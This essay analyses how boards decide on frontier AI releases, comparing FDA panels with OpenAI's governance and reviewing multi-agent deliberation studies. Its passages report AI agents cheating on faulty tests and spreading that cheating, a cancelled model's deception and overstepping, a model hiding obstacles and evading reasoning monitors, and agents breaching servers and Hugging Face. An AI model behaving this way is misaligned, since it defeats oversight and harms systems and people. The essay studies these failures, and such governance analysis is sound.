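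A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how much the choice of members can matter. The FDA was considering whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the panel would include people who promoted the drugs, and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. In July, the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking. This was not necessarily a risky shift, because the panel could have reached the same result without discussion if several members arrived in favour.

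### Drugs and frontier models compared

A committee that judged a frontier model would be in much the same position as an FDA advisory committee. In both, a few experts have limited time to decide whether a developer's evidence is good enough, and the developer has a financial interest and knows the product better than they do. Simultaneous voting, neutral questions and public reasons would be easy to copy. The FDA also presents its own analysis alongside the company's. Copying that would take more work but would probably be more valuable, because a committee that sees only the developer's tests cannot easily tell what those tests missed.

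The evidence is less similar. Drug trials usually compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, on an outcome chosen in advance, such as survival. Even then, serious side effects often appear only after approval. Tests of an AI model can measure whether it helps someone with a dangerous task under set conditions, but committee members have to infer the likelihood of the outcome of most concern, such as an attack that kills many people. Experts who accept the same test results may still disagree widely about the danger. Members have less evidence to check their opinions against, so the committee's conclusion may depend more on who sits on it.

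An FDA refusal is also legally binding, while a negative vote on an AI model usually is not. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. The United States has no such general requirement for AI models, although some members of Congress have proposed one. Without a regulator, an advisory committee would depend on the developer to act on its doubts. A regulator might still reject the committee's advice, as the FDA did when it approved aducanumab.

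FDA committees meet in public and consist mostly of outsiders, whereas a company's release body normally meets in private and may include colleagues who depend on one another for promotion. Chan and Markou acknowledge that their results might not carry over to such groups. Members of a permanent in-house committee may have more to lose by disagreeing, which would make a procedure that draws out their views more valuable. But they may also speak more freely without an audience, which would leave less to improve. Publishing the deliberations would let outsiders find out which is true, though some details of a model's dangerous abilities would have to stay secret.

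Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, usually with a doctor's advice, which makes it possible to learn from early cases. Suppose a drug seriously harms one in 1,000 users and 100,000 people are due to take it. The expected number of victims is 100, but if doctors notice the problem after ten cases and the drug is withdrawn, the other 90 avoid harm. Now suppose an AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that harms 100,000 people. The expected number of victims is again 100, but there would be no early cases to warn of the attack, and many of the victims may never have used the model. A committee that accepted the same expected harm in both cases would take a greater risk with the model, because it would have less chance to correct a mistake.

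An AI model is sometimes easier to withdraw than a drug. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within minutes, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has copied them can keep using it. The case for a demanding committee is therefore strongest for models with published weights and for harms that could happen before anyone can switch the model off.

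## Whether groups of AI models shift toward risk

Companies already have several language models exchange arguments and then vote or merge their views into one recommendation. A body deciding whether to release a frontier model could use such a group to review the model's safety tests. If discussion makes the models in the group more willing to accept risk, a company that tests each one alone will miss the change.

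### A committee of five agents

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) uses a typical set-up in which five agents read the same policy problem with three options. Each agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, every agent reads the earlier arguments, writes its own and states how strongly it favours each option. The committee then makes a final decision.

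Researchers configured a computer so that exact reruns of a committee of AI agents gave identical results, then reworded or reformatted the problem without changing any facts. Across 12 problems, these changes often led the committee to a different decision. Decisions were usually less sensitive to wording when the agents judged once, without discussion. One run is therefore poor evidence of what a model committee would decide, and an experiment on choice shifts needs many runs with varied wording.

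### Polarization and risk

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Moscovici and Zavalloni's polarization experiment for AI models. The researchers gave four agents starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of +1.5. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, then each rated it again. The researchers ran the experiment with 24 combinations of model and wording, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B.

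The average opinion moved by −0.09 points, slightly toward neutral. With a standard deviation of 0.56 across the 24 combinations, the true average shift probably lies between about −0.33 and +0.15. The French students' opinion of de Gaulle had moved by +0.28 on the same scale. In 21 of the 24 runs, the agents' final average lay between 1 and 2, which suggests they compromised.

The researchers also added a sentence to every agent's instructions. Adding "You would rather not be the one holding the group up" lowered the shift by 0.23 points, the only reliable effect on the shift. A sentence encouraging agents to say what they really thought made discussions two and a half times as long but did not reliably change the result.

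These groups were not discussing risk, and the selection of models may have favoured moderate results. Liu and colleagues used only three of the seven models they considered, and required that a group's opinion be able to move in either direction, which would have excluded a model whose groups always ended at +3. Other models may behave differently. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups from some model families finish outside the range of their members' starting opinions, which compromise cannot explain.

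The most direct test of risk-taking is Okada, Garg and colleagues' *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026). Agents played a game in which they chose one of nine positions. Higher positions earned more but raised the chance of a predator attack, which took away a fixed amount. Each agent played 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner, in which both received the midpoint of their two choices as their position. The partners could learn from each other's choices but did not talk. Instructions gave 800 agents a risk-seeking, neutral or risk-averse character.

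| Characters in the pair | Average position alone | Average choice in the pair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky | 7.18 | 6.93 | −0.25 |
| Risky and neutral | 5.82 | 5.76 | −0.06 |
| Risky and averse | 5.15 | 5.67 | +0.52 |
| Neutral and averse | 3.78 | 4.14 | +0.36 |

For mixed pairs, the figures for playing alone are the average of the two characters' results. The boldest pairs became a little more cautious and the most cautious pairs became bolder, which is the opposite of polarization. The average choice across all pairs rose only slightly, from 5.48 to 5.63. In a separate run of 100 agents without assigned characters, the average fell from 4.26 to 4.01.

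Like people, the agents moved toward their partners. But the more cautious agent usually moved further, whereas in human pairs the bolder person did. The payoffs may explain this difference. Playing alone, risk-averse agents averaged 7.70 points a round and risky ones 14.68, so a cautious agent had more to gain by moving. All the agents were copies of Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, and they played without talking to each other, so the results don't show how arguments would affect them.

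### A majority on the unsafe side

Discussion can lead models to a dangerous choice if someone stacks the group in its favor. In Mao, Xu and colleagues' *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026), five agents debated 100 cases that mixed sound advice with hazardous advice, such as using an obsolete, insecure encryption standard. A separate arbiter model then read the evidence and the debate and decided.

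The arbiter never adopted the hazardous advice in the neutral condition, where one agent was on the unsafe side. When the researchers assigned three of the five agents to argue for the advice, the arbiter adopted it in 91 per cent of cases after one round. The figures for longer debates conflict. One analysis gives 100 per cent, while another gives 23 per cent after three rounds. The lower figure is mainly due to 76 per cent of the arbiter's replies being unusable.

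This is evidence that the arbiter followed the majority against evidence that the same model judged correctly when it read no debate. It doesn't show that models talk one another into unsafe choices, because the unsafe majority was there from the start. Mao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by having the arbiter commit to a judgment of the evidence before reading the debate. The arbiter then read the debate with names and titles removed, and could change its decision only for a reason based on evidence. Unsafe choices fell to 2 per cent or less in the main comparison. The four models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

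### Moral dilemmas and failing investments

Exposing some people to harm for the benefit of others is partly a moral decision, and copies of a model shift on moral questions when they talk. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable harmful acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In dilemmas about direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 80 per cent greater in groups. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

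Human groups also become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm a few people for the greater good. Keshmirian and colleagues attribute this to people giving more weight to consequences in groups, but they found different patterns among the models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when that had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with worse consequences, so "utilitarian" does not describe them well.

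The agents in groups had six rounds to reconsider, and a model that reconsidered alone for as long might shift too. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and for GPT-4.1 the effect was significant only in groups of three. The dilemmas concern harm that is certain, so they do not show how groups treat a small chance of harm.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's investment case to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Working alone, the model put $4.65 million of the new $20 million into the division it had chosen when that division had done badly, and $14.41 million when it had done well. Staw's students had put about $13 million into a failing division they had chosen, so the model showed little sign of escalation of commitment.

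The researchers then had two copies exchange three rounds of messages about a failing division. They report escalation in 249 of 251 trials (99.2 per cent) when the copies decided as peers, and in 115 of 249 (46.2 per cent) when one decided and the other advised.

Someone should check these rates before anyone relies on them. They imply 364 escalations in all, or about 182 in each condition if hierarchy made no difference. But Barkett and colleagues give the expected number as about 68 in each condition, or 136 in all. By their own counts, 136 trials had no escalation, so they may have swapped the two categories somewhere. If the swap affected the rates themselves, the peers almost always abandoned the failing division. In the discussion section, they also describe the models' decisions in this experiment as rational.

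### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another without making any joint decision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault.

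When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record showed them both a method that worked and what the group tolerated.

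In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. None of the agents in these networks cheated on a second problem. But in smaller experiments, agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation.

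Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Others showed that the effect varies considerably between models.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The rates in the first column are higher than the rate for agents working alone, probably because a sentence about how the system accepted code was enough to encourage cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is the best evidence on recent models. Newer models were not uniformly safer in groups, since gpt-5.6-luna cheated more than the older gpt-4.1. However, the task involved obeying a clear rule, and safety reviewers often have to decide how much danger is acceptable when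 no rule settles the question.

### Why copies are not independent reviewers

Groups of models and groups of people get similar results on some reasoning problems but reach them differently. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three agents with 500 human groups on versions of a logic puzzle. In both kinds of group, discussion improved on the average member's first answer more often than on the best member's. But the agents followed majorities more, shared less of what only one of them had noticed, and settled on an answer earlier. In 35 per cent of the runs where all three agents began with the right answer, at least one had abandoned it by the end. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may abandon right answers less often.

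Models also agree with one another too readily to stand in for human groups. Shao took human groups that had discussed a puzzle, gave each agent one participant's first answer, and let the agents discuss the same puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The matching groups of DeepSeek V4 Flash agents did so 85 per cent of the time in ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Groups of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from another family, also agreed more often than the human groups.

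When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, agreement fell to 31 per cent in chat mode but was still 91 per cent in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents needed almost no discussion to reach the same answer, although they had started from different people's answers. Some of this agreement reflects skill, because they usually solved the familiar puzzle correctly. But when Shao relabelled the cards to disguise the puzzle and let the agents see one another's messages again, 74 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. A human committee that was nearly always unanimous might arouse suspicion, but copies of a model normally agree, whether they are right or wrong.

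*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pull on questions of judgment. In about 65 to 76 per cent of cases, the group's majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly, even when agents began with different evidence and opinions. Larger groups may not weaken this pull. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) simulated chats of up to 32 agents with the old and small LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the agents' messages became more alike in the larger groups.

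Copies of a model share these tendencies because they have the same weights and training. Adding more copies may therefore help as little as adding human reviewers who all rely on the same test report. Giving the copies different job titles will not help if none of them can recognise a particular warning sign.

Using different models can help, but only if they make different mistakes. Tak and colleagues found that groups of different models improved more on average because their members began with more varied answers. After the researchers adjusted for that variety, mixing models made no further difference. Mixed groups were also more likely to lose the best member's first answer during discussion. A release body that uses several models as reviewers should therefore test whether their errors differ on past cases with known answers, and keep each model's judgment from before the discussion.

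## Who decides on the release of frontier AI models

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides what to do with reviewers' advice. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out this procedure. It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's rules partly resemble its rivals'. Its two main safety reports parallel ones that Anthropic uses, and it drew on Meta's framework when choosing which dangers to track. But companies can require the same reports and still have people in different roles make the final decision, so one can't infer from OpenAI's chain of command who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

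### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

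Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group may find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower, more thorough investigation. It can also weigh other evidence, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

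If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then request more tests or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. The group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two members who both estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent could reasonably disagree about whether they do. As with the five members who had five different limits, the outcome depends on who sits in the group and how it settles disagreements.

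The required safeguards can also depend on competitors. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Suppose OpenAI would normally want filters that stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival's filters stop only 80. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could settle for 85. This has some logic, because holding a model back prevents less harm when an equally dangerous one is already available, but it means that a less careful company can lower OpenAI's standard.

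### Who appoints the advisers

The chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a majority could not overrule the chair. The framework sets no minimum number of members and no voting rule.

Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by failing to finish its work. Changes to the framework itself follow the same procedure, in which the group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The person the rules are meant to restrain can therefore rewrite them unless the board objects.

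| Person or body | Who appoints them | Role in a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation | No |
| Chair of the group | Leadership | Settles what the group recommends | No |
| Chief executive or delegate | The company's board appoints the chief executive | Decides and accepts any remaining risk | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Reviews decisions and can require changes | Yes |
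| Outside testers | OpenAI | Test the model and report | None in the framework |

### The board committee and its veto

The Safety and Security Committee is the only body in the table that can overrule the chief executive. Its powers grew out of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when the part of the organisation that builds and sells AI became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions.

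According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, the most important of these is that when making safety and security decisions, the new corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the corporation to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release.

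OpenAI's framework already allowed the board to reverse a release decision. But the company wrote the framework and can amend it, whereas it made the 2025 commitments to two state attorneys general.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data had delayed a release without a formal request. He also said the company had not pushed back.

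This is more than many critics of the arrangement might have expected. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

How well such a veto works depends partly on how often the committee reviews releases. Suppose the chief executive and the board committee each independently pass 20 per cent of unsafe models, like the reviewers in the earlier voting example. If both must approve every model, 4 per cent of unsafe models are released. If the committee examines only one release in four and lets the rest through, the figure is 16 per cent. The framework lets the committee review decisions but does not require its approval for each release. However, Kolter did mention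 a "final review", which suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release.

### Part-time members on two boards

The assumption that the two reviewers judge independently is the weakest part of that calculation. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain objects that the nonprofit can hardly provide independent oversight if nearly the same people run both organisations. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had not named one, although it had added two directors to both boards. They were David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

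A director who sits on both the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards may learn about a dangerous project early, but may also have approved its budget. A director who approved the budget and later reviews the project for the nonprofit is in the same position as the committees that escalated their commitment to something they had approved themselves.

The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the corporation. The nonprofit had hired people for its charitable work but had no chief executive. Part-time members without staff would have to rely largely on what the company tells them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the committee's budget and staff numbers.

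The extent of the committee's authority is also unclear. It covers "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that would show what those words include. Some of the riskiest decisions come long before a release, and a veto over releases does little good if a model causes harm during testing. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed testing. Agents later broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

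### What has changed since August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was the breach, and the other was that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

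OpenAI also introduced closer monitoring that uses about 20 per cent more computing power and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. Monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

The framework listed no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Until the company had specified suitable safeguards, it was supposed to halt development. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

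Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it needed them instead of following a standard set in advance. OpenAI could reply that it slowed its training and specified safeguards before the release, as the framework required. Both points have merit, but a company that writes the standard for a particular model after building it will be tempted to choose one that the model can meet. Research on escalation also supports setting the standard in advance, since people were more willing to abandon a failing course when they had set a minimum target beforehand.

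The old structure was still in use in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next major release, includes an assessment under the framework. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and High for the other two dangers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage that gives these ratings, in which OpenAI writes "we determined" and names no person or body.

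The staff who support the process may have changed more than the formal powers have. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Safety Advisory Group depends on the people who write its reports for information, so a reorganisation could affect its advice without any change to the framework.

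OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice, has also caused confusion about which rules apply. It does not change how release decisions are made, and it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for the details. For European purposes, the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees the risks. When announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

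Not For Private Gain regards the framework OpenAI published under the California law as a weaker version of its older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside input. This difference matters legally because a company risks penalties if it breaks the framework it publishes under the law, which does less to enforce the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework.

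### What outside testers can do

Outside testers have no vote, but they can change what the company releases. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all the safeguards on, the model consistently refused to help people evade biological screening, but an early version rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that check for dangerous biology. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request.

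SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Four days leaves little time to fix a problem that appears only in the final version, so the early findings were probably more useful. Testing by invitation also has limits. OpenAI chose the tester and the starting date, and could legally have released the model without making the change.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a more lasting arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The three dismissed employees had called for this in October, among other things. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who are allowed to publish their findings have some leverage over a release even without a veto,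 if they can publish in time.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said tests had found high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

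A tendency to deceive is dangerous in combination with a tendency to overstep. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports honestly, its user can find out and stop it, but an agent that hides what it has done may continue for much longer. Such findings also matter to the release decision under the framework, because one way for OpenAI to argue that a model is safe is to show that it has few signs of deception or scheming. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have made that argument hard to defend.

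It is not publicly known who decided to cancel the release. Jain explained the decision, but under the framework the final choice belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, or the board committee may have stepped in. Employees could also have withdrawn the model before either body considered it. If the committee overruled the chief executive, the case is strong evidence that its veto works. If the chief executive followed the advisers' recommendation, the case shows that advice can stop a release without a veto. Without knowing what happened, the most that can be concluded is that the process can stop a model shortly before its planned release.

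The decision had a commercial cost. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson also considers the suspicion that such announcements are publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. That explanation is less convincing because there were signs that talk of unsafe models was making investors nervous.

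OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model while it worked on the failings. Seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the safety results, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

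These results suggest that a model may have to behave about as well as the last one released. That would be a weak standard if the last one had serious faults. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. But a company that compares each new model with its predecessor can accept a little more risk each time and end up accepting much more without ever deciding to.

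### Approval from outside the company

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but that no private company should make such decisions. Each has a financial reason to offer the best model on the market, and a careful company loses customers to a less careful one. OpenAI's record is another reason for doubt, since its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them, and some members of Congress have proposed a similar requirement.

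A common approver would also reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, five actors each had a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful action, so there was a 67 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead. If the five are AI companies that also need approval from a regulator with the same error rate, and the regulator makes one judgement for all of them, the chance falls to about 13 per cent.

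A regulator's mistake in refusing a safe model also affects everyone. If each company wrongly refuses to release a safe model 10 per cent of the time, at least one of the five will almost certainly release theirs. If a regulator makes the same mistake equally often, the public has a 10 per cent chance of getting none of them. Losing a model that could help find new medicines would be serious, though the loss would be temporary if the companies could supply more evidence and apply again.

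A regulator would also need people who can test the most capable models. In June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposes national rules based on existing state laws. The plan would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the plan's requirements appear as a list but have to be met in sequence. The most important ones, such as evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated.

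The same objection applies more strongly to compulsory approval. If nobody could yet test the models properly when Congress gave officials the power to refuse a release, the officials would have to rely on the companies' own reports. Like the fourth reviewer who read the other three's test report, they would catch few of the companies' mistakes. SecureBio's work suggests that a specialist group can find an important weakness within days, but SecureBio examined only biological risks and needed OpenAI's cooperation. A law could require such cooperation and earlier testing.

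A regulator that only approved releases would still miss models that companies use internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before a regulator would have received any application to release them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue certain kinds of training. It describes a full safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. OpenAI has not yet said that anyone outside the company should be able to reject one.

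## Whether the research shows that AI release boards take too much risk

A critic could combine the findings on committees with the facts about AI companies into a single argument:

1. Discussion moves a group further toward its initial lean.
2. The members of release bodies lean toward release.
3. Their discussion settles the matter, rather than one executive or a fixed threshold.
4. Findings from dilemmas, small bets and juries carry over to experts who judge rare, irreversible harm.
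5. Voting rules and procedures do not offset the shift.

Therefore, release bodies accept more risk than their members would alone.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent. The conclusion could still be right for another reason, since majority voting alone can make a group accept more risk than its average member would.

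### Discussion and the initial lean

The first premise is well supported for opinions, since discussion made like-minded students and citizens more extreme. The evidence on gambles for money is weaker. According to *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings*, recent economics experiments have found somewhat more shifts toward caution than toward risk. A release body may also include real opponents of a release, and the premise applies less to such a body because opinions hardly became more extreme in groups with members on both sides.

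### Which way the members lean

No AI company has published what the members of its release body thought before a meeting, so the argument for the second premise relies mainly on the members' incentives. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can choose people who share their views. Members who want to be reappointed have a reason not to disappoint the leaders.

Financial interests probably also push members toward release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed in August over whether to slow down. Delaying a model could lower the value of those shares, and any member who held some would lose money. The nonprofit whose committee can halt OpenAI's releases owns a stake in the company worth almost $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. The group also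 says that most directors are entangled with OpenAI's business. Competition adds to the pressure. People who approved the spending on a model may also judge it more favorably than newcomers would.

The people who assess the dangers may have similar incentives. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, and warns that these teams also ship the product. It also says that a separate risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may see problems sooner. OpenAI says the research leaders for these areas all report to its head of safety.

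However, people who worry about AI are probably more likely than others to seek work on safety, and some release decisions have favored caution. OpenAI's board committee has formally asked for two delays, and Ray reports that the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't safe enough.

The most direct evidence of caution is about employees. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

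Mills does not say how many employees hold these views, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Most of them also have no vote on releases. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, staff lean toward refusing a release while the executives who decide lean toward approving it. Doubts about the strongest unreleased models also don't show how anyone would vote on a weaker model with tested safeguards.

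Sam Altman, one of the people who decide on releases at OpenAI, has made his views partly public. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work on models, he wrote that the company planned to offer Astra to the general public. According to TechCentral.ie, he also argued against restricting powerful technology to a small group. He thus favored release before the safety work was finished, though perhaps as much because of his beliefs about who should hold power as for commercial reasons. Such a preference does not settle every case, since the next model was cancelled.

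A lean toward release may also be reasonable. A model that reaches a release board has already been through many tests, and if most such models are fit for release, board members should expect the next one to be fit too.

### One decider and many advisers

The third premise is false under OpenAI's written rules, because the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The premise better fits cases where the board committee steps in.

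Fixed thresholds leave more to judgment than they seem to. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic explains that the model did so well on most automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead. The survey was advisory, and one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

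People who take advice may behave differently from people who decide together. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2013), in *Risk-taking in social settings*, found that groups took more risk than isolated individuals when they decided jointly. People who consulted one another and then decided separately took no more risk on average, although their choices became more like those of the people they had consulted. But in Runyan's study, where groups gambled with an essay writer's pay, they shifted further toward risk when they only gave advice. An executive might therefore receive advice that is bolder than the advisers' separate opinions.

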